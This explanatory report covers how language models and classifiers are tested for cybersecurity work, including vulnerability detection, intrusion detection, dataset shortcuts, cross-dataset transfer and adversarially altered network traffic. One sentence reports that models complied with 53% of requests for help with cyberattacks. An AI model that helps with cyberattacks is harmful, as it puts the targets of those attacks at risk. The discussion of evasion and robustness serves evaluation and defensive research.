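# Testing Language Models for Cybersecurity on Several Datasets and Under Adversarial Inputs

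## What a cybersecurity test score measures

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text, including computer code, and then produce text. Security teams use them to look for flaws in software, sort suspicious emails and network traffic, and write code. To measure how well a model does this work, researchers test it on a dataset, a collection of inputs with known answers, and count its right and wrong answers. People use the resulting score to compare models.

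Most of these scores come from testing a model on a single dataset with unaltered inputs. In use, the model receives data from other places and later years, and attackers sometimes alter that data to cause errors. Researchers therefore also test models on data from other sources and on deliberately altered inputs.

### The kinds of test

The simplest tests consist of questions about security. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions like those in professional certification exams, on subjects from Cisco networking to ISA/IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial control systems. The model receives five example questions with answers, then the real question, and gets credit only if it picks every correct option and no wrong one. The paper uses 80%, a typical pass mark, as the human baseline.

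Vulnerability detection is the task of deciding whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. PrimeVul, a widely used dataset, contains 224,533 C and C++ functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 755 open-source projects, and 6,062 of the functions are vulnerable (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*). The model reads one function at a time and answers "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

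Datasets like this use two public catalogues with similar names. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record describes one vulnerability in a specific product. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a type of weakness, such as copying text into memory without checking that it fits. MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CWE list, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that one CWE weakness can be the root cause of many CVE vulnerabilities. To build a detection dataset, researchers typically start from a known vulnerability, find the code change that fixed it, and label the functions that the fix changed.

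In traffic classification, the model sorts records of network activity into harmful and harmless. Each record is usually a flow, which summarizes one exchange between two machines by the number of packets, their size and the time between them. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded 40 hours of traffic, including attacks, over five days and published it as CIC-IDS2017, which contains about 2.8 million flows. Phishing tests work the same way but use emails or web addresses instead of flows. The Phishing Email Collection is one dataset for these tests.

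In tests of secure code writing, the model produces the code and something else must judge it. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, wrote 189 rules that detect insecure patterns from 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. They ran the rules over open-source code, took the ten lines before each insecure passage, and asked the model to continue. Other prompts described the same code in words and asked the model to write it. The score is the share of answers in which the rules find no insecure pattern. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, the most capable coding model in that 2023 comparison and long since superseded, scored 75%. In a hand check, 96% of the answers the rules flagged were insecure, but the rules flagged only 79% of the insecure answers. If those rates held for Code Llama, the true share of insecure answers was closer to 30% than to the 25% flagged.

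Such rules also give good scores to useless code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that a solution that does nothing contains no weakness. Recent benchmarks therefore run the code and score both whether it works and whether it is safe. SeCodePLT, for example, classifies each answer as failing, working but insecure, or working and secure.

Capture-the-flag exercises come closest to actual hacking. The organisers hide a short string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and the player has to break in to read it. A language model plays by issuing commands over many steps, and it passes only if it returns the flag. Keppler and colleagues mention the NYU CTF Dataset as a collection for testing models in this way.

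Other tests measure whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Bhatt and colleagues also asked their models for help with cyberattacks and found that the models complied with 53% of the requests. This report covers a separate subject, wrong answers to security tasks.

### From counts to scores

A detector that answers "harmful" or "harmless" produces four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful cases that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful cases that it lets through. False positives (FP) are harmless cases that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless cases that it lets through. The usual scores are ratios of these:

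- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, also called the detection rate
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2, the average of the detection rate on harmful cases and the pass rate on harmless ones

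F1 is the most common headline metric in this field, but a detector can get a moderate F1 without distinguishing vulnerable code from patched code. PrimeVul includes a balanced test set of 435 vulnerable functions and 435 patched ones. A detector that flags all 870 gets an F1 of 0.67, as *AEGIS* (2026) notes, with a false positive rate of 100%. The table compares this detector with a hypothetical one that can partly distinguish the two kinds of function.

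| | Flags everything | Flags selectively |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 435 | 261 |
| False negatives | 0 | 174 |
| False positives | 435 | 87 |
| True negatives | 0 | 348 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The two detectors have the same F1, but their balanced accuracy differs. The useless one gets 0.5, the same as flipping a coin. For the same reason, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) uses plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, as its main score on balanced data. Plain accuracy can also be misleading when the data is unbalanced. In an example from *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026), one function in a hundred is vulnerable, so a model that calls every function secure is 99% accurate. Its balanced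 accuracy is again 0.5.

F1 also changes with the share of harmful cases in the data, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose the selective detector keeps its recall of 0.60 and its false positive rate of 0.20 on the whole of PrimeVul, where fewer than 3% of functions are vulnerable. It would raise about 43,700 false alarms and 3,600 correct ones, and its F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.14, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.70. Comparing F1 across datasets with different shares of harmful cases therefore partly compares those shares. When harmful cases are rare, even a low F1 can be well above chance. On PrimeVul data with few vulnerable functions, Weissberg and colleagues measured an F1 of about 0.21 for UniXcoder, the best of the models they tested in 2025, and 0.04 for random guessing.

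Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it uses the rates of missed attacks and false alarms without accounting for the volume of traffic. At a false positive rate of 1%, a network that carries a million harmless flows a day produces 10,000 false alarms a day. Reporting recall and the false positive rate alongside any summary score is safest.

### Why one dataset can mislead

The field relies on few datasets. Chizari, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense*, examined 99 studies published between 2019 and early 2025 and found that only 42 used more than one dataset and nine used four or more. The three most common were collections of network traffic: CIC-IDS2017 in 14 studies, UNSW-NB15 in 11 and NSL-KDD in 10. The review covers machine learning in general, so it does not establish whether the same is true of language models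 alone, but the pattern is similar in secure code testing. In an overview of work from 2025, *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) lists at least four studies that used the same benchmark, LLMSecEval.

Reusing security datasets is harmful mainly because they are seldom fair samples of the world. One reason is that somebody has to stage the attacks. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) audited a benchmark of 3.6 million network flows from household and industrial devices. Excluding one attack type that intercepts other machines' traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. The benchmark's creators also recorded each type of attack in its own time window, so the date alone is nearly enough to determine the correct label.

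A property like that date is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the security question. When Roy and Minu added raw timestamps to the traffic measurements, the average F1 of one tree-based classifier rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. Removing the machine addresses changed the score by only 0.3 points, so the single attacking machine mattered less than one might expect. Each setting was run three times, and most settings had a spread of six to eight points, so only the larger differences deserve much weight. Spurious features can be tiny, such as the three consecutive packets of lengths 60, 182 and 60 that conspicuously mark the botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017, according to *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026).

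Models can also rely on shortcuts when they classify code. Weissberg and colleagues trained a small classifier on only 23 simple measurements of the code, including the number of loops, the number of local variables and the depth of nesting. Its F1 on PrimeVul was 20.3 out of 100, compared with 20.7 for UniXcoder. When the researchers changed code to alter one of these measurements, the language models' predictions tended to shift with it. Complicated functions probably do contain more flaws, so the measurements are not strictly spurious, but using them falls well short of finding the flaw. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most were small and tuned on PrimeVul, so the result needs a new test before it can be applied to current general-purpose models.

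Duplicates are a large problem because a model can answer from memory when the test set contains a copy of a training example. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 384,774 of the 2.1 million flows in a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 because they were exact copies or because identical flows had different labels. The earlier release had worse faults. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists user reports of duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows and labelling errors.

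Wrong labels are harder to find because someone has to check each case. In code datasets, the labelling recipe described above can produce them because a change that fixes a vulnerability often touches other functions too, and the recipe labels them all vulnerable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, checked all 35,849 functions that three popular datasets label vulnerable. They had AI agents rebuild the old version of each program, search for an input that triggers the flaw, and run the same input on the fixed version. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%; most of the rest stayed undecided. About one in ten of the distinct function texts labelled vulnerable also appeared elsewhere with a safe label.

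Zhang and Chen re-scored five detectors with corrected labels, and the F1 of all five fell, by 0.04 to 0.27 on one dataset and by 0.05 to 0.09 on another. Some of the fall may be arithmetic, because relabelling functions from "vulnerable" to "safe" lowers the share of positives, which lowers F1. But the fall is also consistent with the detectors having learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes, which would be worrying.

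When a model sees only a single function, there may be no right answer to learn. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found that in almost all the cases they examined, nobody could tell whether a function was vulnerable without seeing how the rest of the program calls it. A model that scores well on such functions in isolation must be basing its answers on something other than the flaw.

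### Cross-dataset testing

Same-dataset testing, which some papers call self-testing, scores a model on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. Cross-dataset testing scores the model on a dataset collected separately from the one used to train or tune it. A spurious feature that comes from one laboratory's equipment should not help the model on data from another laboratory.

Results on several datasets form a matrix, where S(i, j) is the score of a model trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j. The diagonal entries S(i, i) are same-dataset scores, and the rest are cross-dataset scores. Scores are best compared within a column, S(j, j) against S(i, j), because the test set stays fixed and only the training source changes. Within a row, the test set changes, and so do its difficulty and share of harmful cases.

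In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) trained two tree-based classifiers, which are not language models, on CIC-IDS2017 and its successor CIC-IDS2018. The table shows his classifiers' balanced accuracy in telling attacks from harmless traffic. Where the training and test datasets are the same, it shows the best result from the four model sizes he tried.

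| Classifier and training data | Tested on 2017 | Tested on 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 2017 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Random forest, 2018 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost, 2017 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| XGBoost, 2018 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Campos concludes that performance drops sharply between datasets. This holds for XGBoost, which loses 0.18 in the first column and 0.06 in the second, but the random forest loses almost nothing. The same-dataset scores on the diagonal were already low because Campos held out whole attack campaigns, so that near-identical flows from one attack could not appear in both training and test data. On the 2017 data, the same kinds of classifier reach an F1 of 0.997 with the usual random split, but the best F1 is 0.596 with whole campaigns held out. A stricter same-dataset test would therefore already have exposed much of the apparent loss between datasets. Gaps of a few hundredths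 mean little because the cells are not perfectly matched, as the cross-dataset runs used only the features and labels that the two datasets share.

All this assumes that the training set is known, as it is for a fine-tuned model, one whose training somebody has continued on a particular dataset. A prompted model gets only instructions and perhaps a few examples, and the company that built it trained it on an enormous and mostly undisclosed body of text. With no known training set to label the rows, the matrix shrinks to a single row of scores on several test sets. Keppler and colleagues produced such a row for models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now superseded. The top models scored close to perfect on two general security tests, but none scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring products from the security vendor Fortinet.

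A row like that is good evidence against reporting the general score as "security knowledge", but weaker evidence about why the scores differ. The Fortinet questions may be harder, or the training text may have contained less about them, or it may have included the general test questions. The usual remedy is to compare test sets from different sources that have the same task and similar difficulty.

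### Altered inputs and the attacker behind them

The second check uses the same dataset but changes the inputs. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model answer wrongly. The test is fair only if the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Renaming a variable, for example, is a meaning-preserving edit because the program still behaves the same way.

The edits a test should allow depend on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by these attributes. The relevant type here is evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model so that it misclassifies them. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

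In Zaro's worked example for network traffic, the attacker wants a known attack to pass as harmless. The attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's server replies, so Zaro allowed changes to only 42 of the 82 measurements of each flow. Each change could be at most roughly a doubling of a typical measurement, and the altered values had to remain possible, so a minimum could not exceed the mean. Some of the simulated attackers had access to the model's internals, and others only to its scores.

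Given a set of permitted edits, robust accuracy has a strict definition. For each test input x, let E(x) be every version of x that the threat model permits. Then

robust accuracy = (number of inputs x that the model answers correctly both as they stand and in every version in E(x)) / (number of inputs)

The clean score is the fraction of unaltered inputs that the model answers correctly, so robust accuracy can never exceed it. The conditional attack success rate, which links the two, is the share of those correct answers that the attack turns into errors. If a model's clean score is 90% and permitted edits turn a third of its correct answers into errors, its robust accuracy is 60%. A related measure, complete resistance, is the share of initially detected harmful cases that the model still detects under every attack tried.

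In practice, testers can't try every edit, so they run a few attacks. A stronger attack could lower the score, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Some studies report only the score under the single most damaging attack, which is a looser bound. Suppose a model answers all of 100 inputs correctly, but one attack makes it fail on ten of them and a second attack makes it fail on ten others. Its accuracy under the worst single attack is 90%, but it answers only 80 of the inputs correctly whichever attack is used. Zaro's robustness score is of this looser kind, although an exact search for evasions within the same limits confirmed the score for the two tree-based detectors.

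### Two separate risks

Cross-dataset testing guards against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it later receives. Shift can occur when networks get new equipment, programmers adopt new libraries, or phishing emails arrive in another language. These changes are not made with the model's weak points in mind, whereas adversarial inputs are designed to exploit them.

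A detector that catches altered versions of known attacks may still miss kinds of attack it has never seen. Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for unseen ones, with a few truly unseen attack families added to confirm that the substitute worked, but the results differed widely. Four detectors, again not language models, still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks after the most damaging alteration within the limits. When Zaro removed a whole family of attacks from the training data and tested on that family, average detection fell to 76.2% for the best detector and 22.8% for the worst, at the same target of 1% false alarms. The gap also appeared on a second dataset, and when three of the detectors were trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic.

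This is because an altered attack stays close to the original in its measurements, while a new family may not resemble anything in the training data. Zaro kept the network the same throughout, so even the new families were a milder shift than moving to another organisation's traffic would be.

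## Intrusion detection: one comparison with three different results

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (September 2026) compared a language model with a conventional classifier for intrusion detection and got a different result in each of three tests. The two were almost level on held-out traffic from the training network. The conventional classifier did much better on traffic from another organisation's network. The language model did much better when the researchers altered attacks to resemble normal traffic.

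The conventional classifier is XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A tree sorts a flow by comparing its measurements, one after another, with thresholds. The language model is RoBERTa-base, released in 2019, which has about 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). Atif and Ali fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, here about 0.8% of the total. Because RoBERTa reads text, they wrote each flow as a line of names and values, such as `IN_PKTS=12`. XGBoost received the same values as numbers, without the names.

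### Two networks in one format

Traffic datasets usually aren't interchangeable because their creators measured different features. In *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021) compared four popular datasets and found only three features common to all of them. They then extracted the same 43 features from the raw recordings of each, using NetFlow, a traffic summary format that most routers can already produce. The features include the bytes and packets sent in each direction, the duration of the flow and the number of packets in each size range.

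Atif and Ali used two of the converted collections. UNSW-NB15, from the Australian Centre for Cyber Security, has 2.4 million flows in this format, of which 4% are attacks. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, has 18.9 million, of which 12% are attacks. Since precision and F1 change with the share of attacks, they drew 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 harmless ones from each collection. They also dropped port numbers and DNS query numbers, which identify a connection but don't describe what happened in it.

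The two collections label different attacks. UNSW has exploits, probes and malformed inputs, while CIC has mostly traffic floods and password guessing. Only denial of service appears in both. Atif and Ali therefore reduced the task to attack or harmless, which makes a common score possible but hides which attacks a model misses. Moving a model from one collection to the other also changes both the network and the kinds of attack. New attacks alone can make a detector fail. Zaro's XGBoost caught on average only 40% of the attack families missing from its training data.

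### Almost level on familiar traffic

For the same-dataset test, Atif and Ali trained on 70% of each sample and tested on the remaining 30%. On UNSW, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.9966 and RoBERTa had 0.9938. On CIC, the scores were 0.9776 and 0.9745. The researchers call this a statistical tie, which is slightly too strong, because on both datasets RoBERTa scored below the worst of XGBoost's four runs. On UNSW, RoBERTa made about 190 errors in 30,000 flows, and XGBoost made about 100. Their accuracy is still about equal for most purposes. They differ far more in speed, with XGBoost processing about 5,800 times as many flows per second.

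Both scores are probably too high. Atif and Ali count only 8,350 distinct flows among the 15,000 attack flows in the UNSW test set, and they describe no step that removes duplicates, so many test flows probably have exact copies in the training data. A stricter split is hard to make with these files. Campos's scores fell sharply when he held out whole attack campaigns. He rejected the NetFlow versions because they don't preserve the time boundaries he needed to separate campaigns.

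### Moving to the other network

For the cross-dataset test, the researchers trained on the whole sample from one network and tested on the whole sample from the other. The table gives the results in both directions. The false positive rates in the last two columns follow from the recall and balanced accuracy that Atif and Ali report.

| | XGBoost, UNSW to CIC | RoBERTa, UNSW to CIC | XGBoost, CIC to UNSW | RoBERTa, CIC to UNSW |
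|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8116 | 0.6582 | 0.0730 | 0.0599 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| False positive rate | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When trained on UNSW and tested on CIC, the two models catch the same share of attacks, so XGBoost leads only because it raises fewer false alarms. RoBERTa flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 harmless flows. Flagging every flow would have given an F1 of 0.67, so RoBERTa's 0.6582 is not evidence of a working detector.

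XGBoost's result is better but still not good enough for use on a real network. If both models kept these rates on the full CIC collection, about 30% of XGBoost's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of RoBERTa's. Picking flows at random would do almost as well as RoBERTa, since 12% of all flows in the collection are attacks.

### Time-to-live and the choice of features

These transfer scores depend heavily on which features the models received. Atif and Ali started their search for misleading features with time-to-live, a number in every packet that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The sender's operating system sets it, commonly to 64, 128 or 255, and each router on the way subtracts one. The value on arrival therefore depends on the sender's operating system and distance, not on the sender's intentions. In UNSW, different machines generated the attacks and the harmless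 traffic, so time-to-live is a spurious feature that almost determines the label.

Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*, had already measured this effect. On the original version of UNSW-NB15, a classifier given a single feature based on time-to-live did about as well as one given all 38 features. They could think of no plausible reason for this in a real network, compared the feature to a "hidden label", and suspected that the result came from where the attacking and victim machines were placed in the test network. They recommended removing all three time-to-live features before any evaluation.

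Atif and Ali looked for other suspect features by training a one-threshold classifier on each feature alone and examining any feature whose F1 exceeded 0.90. A high F1 doesn't show whether a feature predicts the label because it reflects the laboratory's equipment or because it reflects the attack itself. So they removed the suspect features in three stages and checked at each stage how well XGBoost transferred from UNSW to CIC.

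| Removed so far | Features left | Same-dataset F1 | Transfer F1 | Attacks missed after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 96.6% |
| Also packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 98.5% |
| Also server flags and window sizes | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 12.9% |

The same-dataset score hardly changed. A reader could not have predicted from a score of 0.9972 that the model would miss nearly every attack on another network, or that removing a few more columns would fix most of the problem. This is the most useful result in the study, and it holds whichever of the two models is better.

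Atif and Ali infer that the misleading information is spread across many features, because removing the packet lengths made transfer slightly worse before the last step made it much better. Their evidence fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the last three columns may have caused most of the failure by themselves. Nearly all of the improvement came when these columns were removed. They record the server's TCP flags and the largest TCP window in each direction. The window is the amount of data a machine is ready to receive, and its default value differs between operating systems, as time-to-live does. Removing only these three columns from the full set would test the simpler explanation, but Atif and Ali report no such run. They also give no transfer score with time-to-live still included, so its effect on transfer remains unknown.

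The staged removal also weakens the comparison between the two models. Atif and Ali kept the 29-feature set because XGBoost transferred best with it, scoring an F1 of 0.8116 on CIC, and then reported that same score as XGBoost's result. In effect, they tested XGBoost on CIC three times and reported the best score. With either of the other feature sets, its F1 would have been below 0.05. Nobody knows how RoBERTa would have done with those sets. The paper's limitations section states that the target network played no part in selection, which is true of RoBERTa's saved training checkpoints but not of the features. A fair test would choose the features on a third network and use CIC only once, at the end. Either BoT-IoT or ToN-IoT could serve as the third network, since both already exist in the same 43-feature format.

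RoBERTa's score also comes from a single training run. The researchers ran a random forest, another method based on decision trees, four times on the same transfer test, changing only the random seed. Its F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.76, a wider range than the gap between XGBoost and RoBERTa.

### Transfer in one direction only

When trained on CIC and tested on UNSW, both models catch less than 4% of the attacks, and their balanced accuracy is at chance level. Models trained on UNSW score above 0.99 on it, so the dataset is not hard in itself.

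Atif and Ali suggest that the kinds of attack explain the difference. Floods dominate CIC, so a model trained on it may learn that attacks are large, and so would flag few of UNSW's quiet exploits and probes. A model trained on UNSW would have to learn subtler signs, some of which might also appear in floods. This explanation is plausible but untested. An easy check would be to count how many attacks of each type the models catch, which Atif and Ali name as the next step.

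The choice of features could produce the same pattern. The researchers picked the 29 features for transfer from UNSW to CIC, and nobody looked for a set that works the other way. With 36 or 32 features, transfer from UNSW to CIC failed just as badly as the reverse. Atif and Ali also capped extreme values in both collections at levels calculated from UNSW, although some CIC flows are far larger than anything in UNSW. This may have reduced the floods in CIC's training data to UNSW's scale.

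The researchers also describe the asymmetry as common to both models, based on F1. RoBERTa's balanced accuracy is 0.55 in one direction and 0.50 in the other. It fails in both directions, flagging most flows in the first and almost none in the second. Only XGBoost clearly transfers in one direction and not in the other.

An earlier report of one-way transfer shows how easily the share of attacks in a dataset can distort such comparisons. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained four classifiers on each of four datasets in the 43-feature format and tested them on the others. In the most striking case, a tree-based classifier had an F1 of 94.8% when trained on UNSW and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.9% in the opposite direction. Flagging every flow as an attack gives a higher F1 in both cases, 99.8% on BoT-IoT, where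 99.6% of flows are attacks, and 7.7% on UNSW. Layeghy and Portmann also found that the classifier relied almost entirely on time-to-live for its decisions on BoT-IoT.

The same study covers the pair of datasets that Atif and Ali used. The four classifiers scored between 7.7% and 34.9% when trained on UNSW and tested on CIC, and between 0.05% and 9.6% in the other direction. Flagging everything as an attack would score about 21% on CIC, and only one of the four did better. On this evidence, transfer from UNSW to CIC also worked poorly before Atif and Ali removed features. Their balanced samples make the remaining asymmetry easier to interpret.

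### Moving attacks toward normal traffic

For the third test, the researchers returned to UNSW and altered its attack flows. They calculated μ, the average of the harmless flows in the training data, and moved each attack flow x part of the way toward it:

x′(ε) = (1 − ε)x + εμ

The strength ε runs from 0, which leaves the flow unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the average harmless flow. If an attack flow has 2 packets and the average harmless flow has 42, a strength of 0.5 gives 22.

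Blending can produce impossible values, so the researchers corrected the result. No value could be negative, packet and byte counts had to be whole numbers, and a flow could not retransmit more bytes than it contained. Six categorical features, such as the protocol, stayed fixed, while the other 23 could change.

Each test set contained 15,000 altered attacks and the same 15,000 unaltered harmless flows, so the false positive rate stayed at 0.6% for XGBoost and 0.8% for RoBERTa at every strength. The detection rates in the table follow from those rates and the F1 scores.

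| Strength ε | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 | Attacks XGBoost detects | Attacks RoBERTa detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9966 | 0.9938 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.9718 | 0.9703 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.9702 | 0.9797 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 0.6917 | 0.9552 | 53% | 92% |
| 0.20 | 0.6191 | 0.9675 | 45% | 94% |
| 0.30 | 0.7408 | 0.9553 | 59% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 0.8202 | 0.8884 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 0.7720 | 0.9448 | 63% | 90% |
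| 0.70 | 0.6552 | 0.9247 | 49% | 87% |

Atif and Ali treat 0.5 as a representative strength, where RoBERTa scores 0.9448 and XGBoost 0.7720. The models are level at 0.05, and RoBERTa leads by 35 points at 0.2 but only 7 at 0.4. XGBoost's score falls, recovers and falls again as the strength increases. Atif and Ali think this is because trees decide by thresholds, so a flow moving toward the average can cross one threshold into "harmless" and a later one back into "attack".

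A real attacker would use whichever strength works rather than a representative one, so the lowest figures, 45% for XGBoost and 81% for RoBERTa, matter most. Even these are upper bounds, since the attacker could pick a different strength for each flow.

At a strength of 1, the formula reduces to x′ = μ, so all 15,000 attacks become identical. XGBoost then has an F1 of 0 and RoBERTa has an F1 of 0.9959. Each score reflects a single decision counted 15,000 times, so Atif and Ali are right to base no claim on the difference.

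The harmless flows have to stay in the test. Without them, every alarm is correct, so a detector that flags everything would seem perfectly robust. The researchers' first version contained only attacks, and a review of the design with Anthropic's model Claude revealed this flaw.

The test included ordinary harmless traffic, which rules out that RoBERTa was flagging everything, but it may not have recognised the altered attacks as attacks. At a strength of 1, it flagged flows whose values were those of the average harmless flow. A few very large flows can pull that average far from the typical flow, so it may resemble no real flow, and RoBERTa may be flagging blended flows because they look odd. That would also fit its false alarms on CIC, although the version trained on CIC flagged hardly anything on UNSW. Blending harmless flows in the same way and counting the false alarms would help show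 whether RoBERTa is recognising attacks or reacting to odd values.

### Whether an attacker could produce the altered traffic

An attacker sends packets, and a monitoring system calculates the features from them. Atif and Ali changed the features directly, so some of their altered flows may be impossible to produce with real traffic.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, July 2026) sorts features by how much control the attacker has over them. Like Zaro, Li treats the traffic the attacker sends as controllable and the replies as fixed, but adds a middle group of combined statistics, such as the rate of connections, which the attacker can influence only indirectly. Of the 41 features in the original version of UNSW-NB15, Li counts 15 as directly controllable, 11 as indirectly controllable and 15 as beyond the attacker's control. Li's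 simulated attacks change only the directly controllable features.

Atif and Ali's attack has no such limit. It changes 23 features, including TCP flags and the bytes and packets that the victim's server sends back. NetFlow stores TCP flags as a sum of codes, one for each flag seen in the flow. A value of 2 means that only the opening flag appeared, and 27 means that four particular flags did. The midpoint, 14.5, doesn't correspond to any set of flags.

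Restricting the features is still not enough, because some are calculated from others. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) makes this point about NetFlow data in general, and blending an attack with the average harmless flow can make such features inconsistent. Suppose an attack flow carries 1,000 bytes in 1 second, and harmless flows average 9,000 bytes, 3 seconds and 5,000 bytes per second. The average rate may not equal the average bytes divided by the average duration. Halfway between the two, the altered flow has 5,000 bytes in 2 seconds, or 2,500 bytes per second, but its rate feature is 3,000. Li's method has the same weakness, as Li acknowledges, and it doesn't check whether the altered attack would still do damage.

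Flaws like these usually make attacks look more successful than they would be in practice, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026). Li measured one part of the effect on NSL-KDD, an older traffic dataset. Rounding packet counts and similar features to whole numbers reduced the attack success rate by 22% to 26% when the permitted changes were large and by about 4% when they were small.

Atif and Ali conclude that their results are an upper bound on robustness because some of the altered flows may be impossible to send. But if real attackers can't use some of the alterations, the detectors would hold up better against real attacks than in the test, which suggests a lower bound instead. A different, stronger attack would lower the measured robustness, however, so the results are neither an upper nor a lower bound on real robustness.

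XGBoost held up better in Zaro's tests, where it still detected over 99% of altered attacks even when a typical feature could change about fivefold. The two studies alter different features, and by different amounts. Atif and Ali blend raw values, so at a strength of only 0.2, a 200-byte flow moved toward an average of 20,000 bytes reaches 4,160 bytes, roughly a twentyfold increase. Zaro's XGBoost withstood evasion but did poorly on unfamiliar attacks, nearly the reverse of its results in Atif and Ali's study.

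RoBERTa's steadiness may not extend to other language models either. Li tested seven models roughly 30 to 250 times the size of RoBERTa, including versions of Qwen3, LLaMA3 and Mistral, although newer models have since replaced them. Li designed the altered flows against an XGBoost model, then tested the language models and LightGBM, a close relative of XGBoost, on the same flows. On UNSW-NB15, the attacks turned 29% of the language models' correct answers into errors, on average, compared with 33% of LightGBM's. The language models were clearly more vulnerable than LightGBM on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, at 69% against 48%, but less vulnerable on a third dataset, HIKARI-2021, at 31% against 44%.

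Li's models had to name the type of attack, so mistaking one attack for another counted as an error even though it would still raise an alarm. The success rates therefore can't be compared with Atif and Ali's detection rates. Li's study did test all its models on the same altered flows, so their results can be compared with each other. Whether the language models or the decision trees were more robust depended on the dataset.

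## Vulnerability detectors tested outside their own dataset

Vulnerability detectors also tend to do worse on a second dataset, but how much worse depends on how the researchers built that dataset. In two studies from 2025, many detectors fell to about chance level. Two other studies from that year reported little or no loss, in large part because their tests were easier. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those tested.

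### How far the public datasets overlap

A cross-dataset test is useful only if the second dataset isn't partly a copy of the first. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, checked seven public datasets for duplicates. They treated each entry as a pair of functions, one from before a fix and one from after it, for a total of 304,726 pairs. After removing spaces and line breaks, they looked for exact matches and deleted 22,767 repeated pairs, 180,241 pairs whose two functions were identical, and 973 pairs whose vulnerable function appeared elsewhere as a fixed one, which left 100,745 pairs.

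Most of the reduction comes from BigVul, a collection mined from fixes in open-source C and C++ projects, so it is weaker evidence of poor data quality than it seems. BigVul lost 177,842 pairs with identical halves. *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) counts 177,736 functions labelled safe in BigVul. Most of these are functions that the fixes left alone, so their text is the same before and after. Li and colleagues almost certainly counted these ordinary safe functions as faulty pairs. The actual duplicates were mostly in CVEfixes, where 54% of the pairs were repeats. In the other five datasets, the three steps together removed only 1.4%.

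Copies between datasets are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues found 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities in DiverseVul and 27.2% in CVEfixes. The pairs shared with DiverseVul make up only about a quarter of that larger dataset. Datasets overlap because their creators collect vulnerabilities from the same public fixes and often include each other's data. For example, the pooled version of DiverseVul used in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) includes BigVul, CVEfixes and three other older collections.

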